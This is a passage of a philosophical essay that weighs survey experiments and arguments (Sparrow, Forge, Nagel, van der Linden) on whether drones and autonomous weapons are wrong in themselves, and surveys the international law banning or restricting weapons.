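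Alparone and her co-authors adapted the story from Walsh and Schulzke's *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), whose American respondents also preferred drones to ground troops. The drone story in the American version always said that no personnel would be at risk, so the experiment could not separate the effect of using a drone from the effect of removing that risk. McDonald and Walsh (2020) later argued that such experiments may overstate how much drones increase support for fighting. Leaders may choose drones for the conflicts that would be most dangerous for ground troops, so the choice of weapon may depend on the kind of conflict.

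These findings don't prove that people ignore courage. *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022) reports a survey that tested whether the public judges strikes by soldiers' courage, the protection of soldiers or the protection of civilians, and concludes that people combine these standards. Still, these experiments show little sign that removing the operator from danger makes people disapprove of an attack.

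The people autonomous weapons would protect do not seem especially keen on them either. *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) found more opposition among military personnel, veterans and their families than among the general public, and the most among active-duty troops. They may have worried about their jobs, or about being shot by their own side's machines, so this only hints that something other than operator risk concerned them.

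### A pilot or a program

In January 2026, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. Some uses were harmless in themselves, such as recommending evacuation routes. Others involved killing, with AI identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting ways to attack, or detecting and destroying enemy units "without human intervention". That last use received the lowest average rating in every country, but its average fell below 4, the middle of the seven-point scale, only in the United Kingdom (3.89).

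The survey also asked whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions without human control. People who objected on principle were no less favourable to the six uses overall, but they were clearly less favourable to the one in which a machine kills by itself. They therefore seem to object to machines deciding to kill, not to military AI in general. However, the ratings don't isolate the effect of the missing human, because the six uses differ in task as well as in degree of automation. They also leave out operator risk, and because the killing machine was called a "defense system", some people may have assumed that it was protecting soldiers under attack.

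*Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) reports an experiment that gives a cleaner comparison. The researchers told 999 Americans about a United Nations operation against Boko Haram, an armed group in Nigeria. A commander could attack a suspected training camp in a village with either a drone whose remote human pilot would choose the target or one whose computer program would choose it. They also said that attacking from afar would keep UN troops out of danger but could endanger civilians. Of the people given no further information, only 7 per cent preferred the autonomous drone.

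Since the troops were equally safe with either drone, operator risk cannot explain this preference. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports a similar result from a 2015 poll by the Open Roboethics Institute. Of those polled, 71 per cent wanted their country to use remotely operated weapons rather than autonomous ones, and 60 per cent would rather be attacked by a remotely operated weapon.

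The preference for human control does not appear everywhere. Arai and Matsumoto (2023), in *Public perceptions of autonomous lethal weapons systems*, expected people in Japan to be less willing to use autonomous weapons in their scenarios, but respondents tended to be more willing. Whether the victims were civilians or combatants strongly affected the answers.

### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

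Many of the Americans who chose the piloted drone said they expected a person to be better at telling insurgents from civilians. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked another 300 Americans to estimate the risk that each drone would hit the wrong target. The average estimates were about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. The 7 per cent figure therefore combines the objection to letting a machine decide with the objection to the mistakes people expect it to make.

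To separate them, the main experiment gave some groups figures from previous operations. These figures showed either that the two drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents or that the piloted drone was more likely to do so. The results appear below, with approximate percentages in the last three rows converted from odds ratios. (Odds of 7 to 93, for example, roughly double to 14 to 93, which is about 13 per cent.)

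| What people learned about the risk to civilians | Share preferring the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing specific | 7% |
| The risk is equal | About 13% |
| The piloted drone is slightly riskier | About 60% |
| The piloted drone is much riskier | About 65% |

People remain averse to the autonomous weapon even when it is as accurate as the human-operated one, since nearly nine in ten still chose the pilot. Most switched to the machine once it was even slightly more accurate. But about 40 per cent still preferred the pilot, and making the machine much more accurate did not significantly reduce that share.

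The second row shows how common the preference for a pilot is, but not how strong it is. If two drones are otherwise equal, even faint unease about the machine is enough to decide the choice. The jump in the third row suggests that many people's unease was faint, because they accepted the machine in exchange for a slight reduction in the risk to civilians. Those who still chose the pilot may object more firmly to machines that decide to kill, or they may not have believed the figures. Because respondents had to pick one of the two attacks, the results also don't identify anyone who thought both were wrong.

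More recent work suggests that people outside the United States respond similarly to accuracy. In *Mind over Metal* (2026), Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues report an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about targeting risks had similar effects on support for autonomous weapons in all four countries, although overall support was higher in China, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, so the Americans' readiness to accept the autonomous drone probably did not result only from reading about Boko Haram.

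*Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) used two large American surveys to examine why people oppose autonomous weapons. It found that moral conviction was common but opponents had different reasons, and some attitudes depended on results, especially the protection of civilians. This fits the pattern in the table, where some people's preferences change with the error rate and others prefer the pilot whatever the rate is.

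### Blame and dignity

Sparrow's worry that nobody can fairly be held responsible when a machine kills does not seem to explain most people's reaction. One group in the drone experiment learned that the two drones were equally risky and that officers would be held accountable for any unlawful killing of civilians. It was no more willing to choose the autonomous drone than the group that learned only about the equal risk. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but those who thought so were no more likely to reject it.

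An earlier American experiment, *Autonomous Weapons and Moral Judgements* (2019), described strikes that killed civilians and varied how autonomous the weapon was. The more autonomous the weapon was, the less people approved of the strike and the less ethical they considered it. But the weapon's autonomy did not change how much they blamed the commanders and operators. On this point the public seems to side with Robillard and Leveringhaus, who think the people who send the weapon remain responsible.

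The evidence about dignity is less consistent. People who scored higher on a set of questions about human dignity were less likely to choose the autonomous drone. But in the survey of 1,037 people, 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a piloted drone and by an autonomous one, although 41 per cent thought killing by the computer program was less ethical. Some people who chose the pilot in the main experiment wrote that killing should be done "by human hands", and others that a person has compassion or can choose not to fire. The last reason resembles Leveringhaus's argument that a human operator can still refuse.

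### An experiment that crosses both factors

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reports the results of Horowitz's own experiment, published in 2016. Support for autonomous weapons was 41 per cent when the story presented them as offensive and no more effective than the alternatives, and 61 per cent when they protected American soldiers and worked better. Charli Carpenter, who had run the 2013 survey, criticised these conditions as favouring the weapons in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), which Horowitz denied. Because the two stories differ in both safety and effectiveness, we cannot tell which factor produced the 20-point difference. Neither story included a weapon fired by a person for comparison.

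None of these experiments varies operator risk and the firing mechanism independently. *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, a study of about 1,500 Americans registered to begin in May 2026, crosses two other factors: the kind of decision, such as the use of autonomous weapons or the work of a judge, and how people govern the AI.

An experiment to answer the question would give the four types of weapon in the opening table the same task, stopping an enemy gun crew of four from shelling a town. One group would read about a pilot who flies over the gun and fires at it. A second would read about a warship within the gun's range, whose sailors have switched their own gun to automatic mode. A third would read about a drone with a pilot in Nevada, and a fourth about a munition that an officer launches from Nevada to search for guns of that type. Every version would state the same chance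 of destroying the gun and the same risk to bystanders. Readers would rate how wrong the killing was and, separately, whether the army should do it. Half of them should read that the gun crew are their own country's soldiers, because people may think differently about killing without risk to the attacker when they imagine being the victims.

Suppose people rate the weapons on a scale where 7 means "very wrong". If the two human-operated weapons, the piloted aircraft and the drone, scored 2 and the autonomous warship and munition scored 4, people would be objecting to the missing human. If the piloted aircraft and the warship scored 2 while the drone and the munition scored 4, they would be objecting to the missing risk. If only the munition scored 4, people would accept a weapon that lacked either the risk or the human but object to one that lacked both. None of the existing studies could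 have detected this last pattern.

*Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) is a good model for comparing attitudes to weapons while keeping the consequences equal. It presented 1,046 Americans with hypothetical military strikes, randomly varying the type of weapon, the expected civilian deaths and the chance of success. Civilian deaths mattered most, but when the other features were the same, people still preferred conventional weapons to cluster munitions, and cluster munitions to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They often chose a strike with a weapon they liked over a less lethal strike with one they disliked. The study did not include autonomous weapons, but the same method could test whether people also object to them when the consequences are equal.

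### From an intuition to an argument

Experiments like these can show what people are reacting to. If someone says it is wrong in principle for a machine to choose whom to kill, but accepts the machine once it is slightly less likely to hit civilians, the objection may have been mostly about mistakes. In that case, a philosopher should not use it as evidence that delegating the decision is wrong even when the machine makes no mistakes. Similarly, Kahn's followers cannot assume that ordinary people share their unease about riskless killing, at least when those people are on the side that benefits.

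The experiments cannot show that an intuition is correct. Only 7 per cent of people choose the autonomous drone under some conditions and 65 per cent under others, but neither figure determines whether using it is right. The people who still prefer the pilot when she is more likely to kill civilians may have recognised the value of her chance to refuse, or they may be accepting needless deaths because machines make them uncomfortable. Deciding which description fits requires a moral argument.

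Experiments also cannot show which influences on a judgement are distortions. Strawser and Kahn could both accept the survey's results and still disagree about people who support drones because their own soldiers will be safe. Strawser would say that these people are responding to a good moral reason. Kahn would answer that they have overlooked how soldiers' right to kill depends on being in danger themselves.

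## Can a weapon be wrong in itself?

According to Olsthoorn, many people in the armed forces see an armed drone as just another weapon, "neither good nor bad" in itself, and think only its use can be ethical or unethical. He compares this to Machiavelli's belief that every new way of fighting has an ancient counterpart, so that firearms do not really differ from catapults. If the military view holds for all weapons, a rifle, a drone and an autonomous munition cannot differ morally as machines, and any objection to one of them must be an objection to something people do with it.

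Some critics condemn a weapon even if nobody ever fires it. They believe that some feature makes it so different from earlier weapons that no use of it could be ethical, and that the only remedy is a ban. Mary Manjikian calls this a "difference argument" in *A Typology of Arguments about Drone Ethics* (2017), a guide she wrote for the U.S. Army War College. Opponents of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons argued this way before opponents of drones did.

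### Is technology neutral?

The military view is a special case of the value-neutrality thesis, which holds that only the uses of technology, and not technology itself, are good or bad. The same rope can tow a car or strangle someone. Heyndels (2023) points out that philosophers seldom defend the thesis explicitly, but Joseph Pitt (2014) does in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"*. Pitt thinks that only people have values, and that nobody can find a value by examining an object. One of his examples is the story that Robert Moses, a New York planner, built low bridges over the roads to Long Island's beaches to keep out buses, and with them poor and black passengers. Historians dispute the story, but Pitt says that even if it is true, a blueprint of such a bridge would show the bridge's height but no prejudice.

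A bridge that is too low for buses keeps buses out whatever its designer wanted, and that is a fact about the bridge, even though Pitt is right that concrete doesn't want anything. Similarly, an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies argues that guns may not kill people themselves, but they make a particular kind of killing much more likely. The essay adds that autonomous weapons can kill people "by themselves", so the slogan in Pitt's title fits them even less well. This point is weaker than it seems, because an officer still has to launch the munition.

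A purely physical description also leaves out what kind of thing an object is. A chemist could list every material in a mousetrap without mentioning mice. To explain what the trap is, we have to include what its designer meant it to do.

The philosopher John Forge uses such aims to argue that designing any weapon is wrong. In an exchange with Jai Galliott, published as Galliott and Forge (2021), *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, he distinguishes three purposes that an assault rifle can serve:

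- its primary purpose, which is what the designer made it to do, namely kill or injure people;
- a derivative purpose, such as frightening an attacker away, which works only because the rifle can kill;
- a secondary purpose, such as holding a flower in its barrel, which has nothing to do with killing.

Forge says that weapons are the only artefacts whose primary purpose is to kill. Galliott objects that cars kill people too, and nobody concludes that engineers should stop designing them. Forge can answer that a terrorist who drives a lorry into a crowd is using it for a secondary purpose, so its designer is not to blame, but the designer of a rifle has no such excuse. Forge thinks anyone who provides a new means of harming people needs good reason to believe that it will prevent at least as much harm as it causes. On this view, a weapons designer can never have such a reason, because people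 will go on copying the design long after the war she had in mind. Soviet factories made T-34 tanks to fight the German invasion, a use Forge thinks was justified. The Soviet army later used the same type of tank to suppress the East German uprising of 1953 and the Hungarian revolution of 1956.

This example supports the military view of the tank better than Forge's view of designers. Forge calls the tanks "qualitatively the same", so nothing about the tank can explain why one use was right and the other wrong. His conclusion is about designing weapons, and even there he asks too much of designers. A designer who cannot guarantee that people will use her weapon well might still reasonably expect it to prevent more harm than it causes. Forge also denies that failing to prevent harm is blameworthy, while Galliott thinks that people with the necessary skill have a duty to prevent it. Galliott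 would rather have conscientious engineers build weapons with safeguards, such as a missile that recognises a red cross and aborts the strike. Whoever is right, Forge's argument counts equally against the designers of rifles, drones and autonomous munitions.

Olsthoorn, who finds it somewhat artificial to separate a drone from its uses, could reply that the features that make riskless attacks tempting, such as long endurance and a satellite link, belong to the machine. But whether they tempt anyone depends on who owns it. A government with enemies hiding in Yemen might be tempted to use a Reaper this way, while one that wants to guard its own coast might not. An exporter might rightly refuse one buyer and accept another, but it would be odd to explain that decision by calling one of two identical aircraft evil.

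### The idea of an evil means

Just war theorists call some means of war *mala in se*, or evil in themselves, because they are wrong whatever the cause and however carefully soldiers use them. The phrase comes from criminal law, which distinguishes crimes such as murder from acts that are wrong only because a law forbids them, such as parking on the wrong side of a street. Morten Dige (2012), in *Explaining the Principle of Mala in Se*, quotes a list by the philosopher Brian Orend that includes mass rape, genocide, poison, disguising soldiers as Red Cross staff, forcing prisoners to fight their own side, and biological weapons. Most of these are acts rather than weapons, and people can commit rape or wear a false uniform without any special machine.

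Dige considers whether the ordinary rules of war can explain what the items on such lists have in common. Some weapons seem evil because they kill civilians and soldiers alike, as landmines usually do, though he notes that this is debatable for mines in a clearly marked area, such as the minefield between North and South Korea. Other weapons seem evil because they do too much damage, either by harming too many people, which Dige calls horizontal disproportionality, or by harming each person too badly, which he calls vertical disproportionality. A bullet containing glass splinters, which surgeons can hardly detect, may hit only one soldier and still be vertically disproportionate.

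Dige thinks the vertical kind is the key to the idea. Even a soldier who is liable to be killed keeps some protection, because there are things that nobody may do to anyone. He argues that rape would be just as wrong if soldiers committed it only against enemy soldiers.

His account gives no reason to distinguish the drone from the autonomous munition. If both carry the same missile and attack the same gun crew, they cause the same burns and the same deaths. A missile that mangles people so horribly that no army should use it would be just as objectionable on a crewed jet.

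Robert Sparrow thinks that none of these explanations works. In *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016), he points out that an army can fence off a minefield to keep civilians out. He adds that if "evil in itself" only meant "indiscriminate or disproportionate", we would not need the phrase. He finds the appeal to suffering more persuasive, but thinks it fails given how much suffering accepted weapons cause. Instead, he looks for a wrong in the way one person treats another.

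### Nagel's principle of directed hostility

Sparrow started from *War and Massacre*, an essay Thomas Nagel (1972) wrote during the Vietnam War. Nagel tried to explain why some acts in war are wrong even when they would lead to a better outcome. He argued that anything hostile we do to a person must be a response to something about that person that makes it appropriate. A candidate who believes his opponent would be a disaster in office is still not entitled to blackmail him over his wife's alcoholism. Soldiers may fire a machine gun at a man who is throwing grenades at them, but they may not distract him by shooting his wife and children, who are no threat to anyone.

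Nagel tentatively suggested asking what one could say to the victim. A soldier who bayonets an enemy could say, "It's either you or me." But nobody could justify the bombing of Hiroshima to its people by telling them that burning them to death would give their government an incentive to surrender.

The principle also restricts what soldiers may do to one another. An enemy soldier is a proper target because he is armed and dangerous, so an attack on him should aim to stop the danger. Nagel thought that poison, expanding bullets and weapons designed to disfigure go further and "attack the men, not the soldiers". He called the use of flamethrowers and napalm an atrocity in every circumstance he could imagine. But he admitted he was unsure why ordinary bullets are any better, since they can kill, and no injury is more permanent than death.

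Even a flamethrower can be used without wronging anyone, for example to burn weeds off an empty runway. But we could call a weapon wrong in itself in a looser sense if *every use of it for its designed purpose* would be wrong. A laser designed to blind people permanently is a plausible example, even if it also had harmless uses. This sense fits most of the weapons that people call evil in themselves, and it makes a weapon's function morally relevant without implying that the physical object is evil.

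### Sparrow's case against autonomous weapons

In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow gives up some simpler objections before he applies Nagel's idea to autonomous weapons. He accepts that software might reliably tell military from civilian targets in a few settings, such as air combat or under water, so autonomous weapons are not inherently indiscriminate. He still doubts that they could recognise everyone who is out of the fight. For example, a warship that has lost its guns and is barely afloat can look like a working one on radar. He also sets aside the worry that robots make war too easy to start, because it applies equally to remotely controlled drones.

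Sparrow's remaining argument begins with the requirement that we acknowledge others as people even while killing them. A soldier does this when she considers whether the man in front of her is a combatant, because she allows that he might have a right not to be attacked. When a machine selects the target, Sparrow says, there is in a sense "no one who decides" whether that man should live or die, so no one acknowledges him as a person.

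Sparrow recognises that this version of the argument depends on treating the robot as the killer. Since the robot is not a moral agent, we could just as well describe it as the means by which an officer kills. The relationship that matters is then between the officer and the gun crew. She does not know which men will die, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. When someone lays a mine, it is not yet settled whom it will kill. If people can use these weapons and still respect their enemies, it seems the officer can launch the munition and still respect the gun crew. Sparrow suspects that a very sophisticated machine might interrupt the connection between her intention and the deaths, which is also how he thinks responsibility is lost. But he accepts that some autonomous weapons that engineers were planning in 2016 would have no agency of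 their own.

Sparrow therefore falls back on convention. Nagel had observed that our culture makes a punch in the mouth an insult as well as an injury. Sparrow adds the example of mutilating an enemy's corpse, which is a war crime even though the dead man feels nothing. Societies differ on what counts as mutilation, but any act they recognise as mutilation expresses contempt. Sparrow thinks that sending a robot to kill people expresses contempt in the same way, by treating them "like vermin". His evidence is the hostility to such weapons that Charli Carpenter found in her 2013 survey of Americans.

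Defenders of autonomous weapons often reply that the victim dies in the same way whether a Hellfire missile comes from a robot, a Predator drone or a crewed Apache helicopter. Sparrow answers that the officer's weapon is the whole system she sends, not only the missile it carries. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* sides with him against a similar point by Paul Scharre, saying that the concern was never that death by robot is more horrible. Both are right that the manner of an act can matter even when its effect is the same. A woman whose husband tells her by text message that he is leaving could reasonably mind that more than hearing the same words in person.

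### Do accepted weapons pass the same test?

In their response to Sparrow, also called *Robots and Respect*, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves deny that autonomous weapons differ in this respect from weapons that armies already accept. An artillery crew may shell a map reference at night without ever seeing the people there. If launching the munition fails Nagel's test, firing the shell seems to fail it too. Sparrow had partly anticipated this objection. He noted that people are already uneasy about landmines and anonymous long-range killing, so the comparison could make those look worse instead of making the munition look better. This position is consistent, but anyone who takes it may have to condemn most artillery.

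The comparison is less damaging to Sparrow's argument from convention, because a convention can give different meanings to acts that are otherwise much alike, as it does with the text message. But it is hard to show that the convention exists. Most Americans in the drone experiment chose the machine once it was even slightly less likely to hit civilians, and most people in a related survey saw no difference in dignity between the two ways of being killed. These answers seem to reflect unease about a new machine more than a belief that using it treats the victims as vermin. The respondents were also imagining their own side launching the weapon, so their answers do not show whether the victims would feel more insulted by it.

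Jenkins and Purves also argue that respect can count in favour of autonomous weapons. If an army would be permitted to send soldiers, but could expect to kill fewer civilians by sending machines, sending the machines is consistent with respect as we ordinarily understand it. Sparrow thinks such arguments rely too heavily on counting deaths. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot defend himself by saying that other soldiers kill three. Sparrow says the standard is arguably perfection, rather than average human performance, when innocent lives are at stake.

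He is right about the negligent soldier, who could and should have taken more care. But an army that has taken all the care it can may still have to choose between two imperfect means of stopping the gun. The neighbouring family's claim not to be killed is stronger than the gun crew's claim to be killed in the customary way. Conventions of respect usually give way in such cases. A doctor who has to open a body to trace the source of an epidemic should do so even though it may offend the dead man's relatives, and she should be sorry if it does.

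Sparrow concedes that his objection could lapse. Artillery and submarines once provoked revulsion, and people got used to them. If the same happens with autonomous weapons, a munition that was once wrong to use could become permissible after sitting untouched in a warehouse for thirty years. Sparrow can still say that a ban would recognise a wrong that exists before any law does, but on his account that wrong does not exist before the revulsion. What he calls "evil in itself" is therefore a relational property that depends on what people take the weapon to express. He admits that his case is weaker than critics of these weapons might like, but he thinks it is strong enough to justify a treaty.

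### Is it wrong to kill someone you have been watching?

Harry van der Linden (2016), in *Arguments against Drone Warfare*, looked for something inherently immoral in killing by drone, because he thought this would strengthen the case for a ban. He doubts that distance makes it inherently immoral, since cruise missiles launched from a ship also let people kill without risk to themselves, and they generally disturb people less. Some of the dangers of distance are also avoidable. An enemy who cannot reach drone pilots at the front may attack them at home, near American civilians, but the air force could move the pilots away from cities or closer to their targets, as it has sometimes done in Iraq.

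Van der Linden considers "deadly surveillance", in which a crew watches a person's daily life at length and then kills him, intrinsically wrong. He compares it to hiding in the wardrobe of an enemy officer's bedroom, watching him sleep, smoke and go to the bathroom for hours, then stepping out to shoot him. His main example is Baitullah Mehsud, the leader of the Pakistani Taliban, whom an American drone killed in August 2009 on the roof of his father-in-law's house. Mehsud had kidney trouble and was receiving an intravenous drip. The strike also killed his wife, her parents and seven bodyguards. Drawing on Nagel, van der Linden argues that the crew attacked Mehsud as a patient among his family, not as a threat.

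The bystanders' deaths are enough to make this strike hard to defend, but van der Linden's objection would apply even if Mehsud had been alone. The objection is less convincing than it first appears, because Mehsud was just as ill whether or not anyone could see the drip. An artillery crew that shelled the same roof without knowing what was happening there would have had less to feel guilty about, but it would have killed the same sick man. Seeing him gives the pilot a better opportunity to recognise a reason for mercy, and perhaps makes it more callous to ignore that reason, but it is hard to believe that turning off the camera would make the killing acceptable.

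Van der Linden also says that it would not have been inherently immoral to kill Mehsud by drone while he was meeting his lieutenants or visiting a bomb laboratory. His argument is therefore against a way of using drones, although he wants to ban armed drones altogether for other reasons, including the risk that they will spread and lead to autonomous weapons. The argument is also awkward for his view of those weapons, because a munition that searches a valley for ten minutes and dives on a gun has not been used to watch anybody's family, and so on this one ground would be less objectionable than the piloted drone.

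### Two drones and one gun

Two identical drones can expose their pilots to very different risks if one is flown from a trench in eastern Ukraine and the other from an office in Nevada. The risk can even change during a single flight. If the pilot in the trench hands over the controls to the pilot in Nevada, the person flying the drone is no longer in danger, but the only change to the drone is where its signals come from. Kahn might say that the handover changes the activity, but he could not say that it changes the aircraft.

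Whether remote flight keeps a drone's pilot safe depends on where the pilot sits and what the enemy can reach. Someone could object that safety is part of the aircraft's function, because its designers gave it a satellite link to protect the pilot. The capacity for remote flight is part of its function, and it is a real difference between a Reaper and a jet with a cockpit. But both drones have that capacity, including the one flown by the pilot in the trench.

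The Phalanx gun, by contrast, does change when a sailor switches it from manual to automatic mode, because its computer now triggers the shot. The engineer could discover this by examining the gun while it was running, without asking where the sailor was or what anyone thought about it.

It is less clear whether the switch turns the gun into another kind of thing. In both modes, the gun's primary purpose, in Forge's sense, is to destroy incoming missiles and aircraft. Lifts once had attendants who started and stopped them, and a lift that works by buttons is still a lift. But someone writing safety rules might well class automatic lifts separately, because no attendant is there to notice a child's hand in the door. How finely we classify machines depends partly on why we are classifying them. Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do once activated. On one reading,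 this makes the Phalanx autonomous even while a sailor is firing it manually, since it could do the job alone. If we instead classify it by what it is doing at the time, it changes kind whenever someone turns the switch.

A software update that let a piloted drone choose its own targets would be a stronger case for a new kind. The hardware would stay the same, but the drone would have a function its designers had not given it before. It seems reasonable to call that a new kind of weapon, but doing so would not settle how we should judge it.

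Suppose the Phalanx is in automatic mode and a missile is approaching. The gun destroys the missile, kills nobody and saves the crew. Leaving it in manual mode would be worse if the sailors were too slow to respond. Now suppose the approaching object is an aircraft whose pilot is lost. Automatic mode might remove the last chance for a sailor to realise this and hold fire. The gun works the same way in both cases, so how it works cannot by itself make its use right or wrong. But how it works does determine which questions we need to ask, such as whether anyone had time to intervene and whether there was a person in the target.

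Sparrow calls the Phalanx automatic and would not count it among the weapons he objects to. His definition covers only systems complex enough that, even when they work perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what they will attack and why. This distinction is sensible, but it means that the objection depends both on the machine firing and on people being unable to predict what it will fire at. How well they can predict this depends on how well they know the machine and where they send it.

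The Phalanx isn't wrong in itself by the looser test either, since it was designed to shoot down missiles. A small autonomous drone built only to hunt people is a stronger candidate. If it were always wrong to let a machine select a human target, every use of this drone for its designed purpose would be wrong, and we could condemn it as we condemn a blinding laser. But the arguments for that premise are much weaker than the arguments against blinding. Even the loss of a last chance to refuse matters little if the drone searches only briefly over a trench an officer has just been watching.

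### What the law bans

International law contains bans of both kinds, and several that are hard to classify. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has a separate protocol for each type of weapon it covers. Its rules on lasers and incendiary weapons appear below, with two rules from other treaties.

| Weapon | What the treaty forbids | What the rule depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Using or transferring lasers designed to blind people permanently | Designed function |
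| Anti-personnel mines | Making, keeping, transferring or using them | Type of weapon |
| Incendiary weapons | Certain attacks, such as dropping them from aircraft on targets among civilians | Use |
| Tear gas | Using it as a method of warfare | Use |

The rule on lasers is the clearest legal parallel to the idea that a weapon can be wrong in itself, and it depends on what the designers intended, so it does not cover a rangefinder that accidentally damages a soldier's eyes. The rule on tear gas depends on use instead. Arms Control Law's *On suicide, riot control and 'other peaceful purposes' under the BTWC* explains that the Chemical Weapons Convention does not count riot control agents as chemical weapons when police use them for law enforcement. Soldiers may not use the same canister in battle. Galliott thinks this rule is a mistake because it deprives soldiers of an alternative to killing.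 Whether or not he is right, even a treaty that people describe as a ban on a type of weapon may depend on how the weapon is used.

A ban on a type of weapon also does not prove that every weapon of that type is evil. The mine treaty forbids mines behind a fence as well as mines in a field where children play. Governments had a good practical reason, since it is easier to check whether an army has any mines than whether it has fenced them all. Similarly, a speed limit applies even to an excellent driver on an empty road.

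In its 2021 position paper, the ICRC combined the two approaches for autonomous weapons. It recommended prohibiting those whose effects people cannot adequately predict and those designed or used to attack people, and restricting the use of the rest. Governments have not agreed to this or any other binding rule on autonomous weapons. The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to the legal news service Jurist. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers was enough to block a mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement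 or were open to negotiating one.

The conference instead told a group of government experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate. Stop Killer Robots complained that the decision delays a prohibition on autonomous weapons that attack people, which would ban a type of machine. The ICRC again called for rules that preserve "meaningful human control", which would govern how people use machines as well as how they build them. A ban on a type of machine would ordinarily be easier to verify, but that advantage may be small here if a software update can turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one hours after an inspection.
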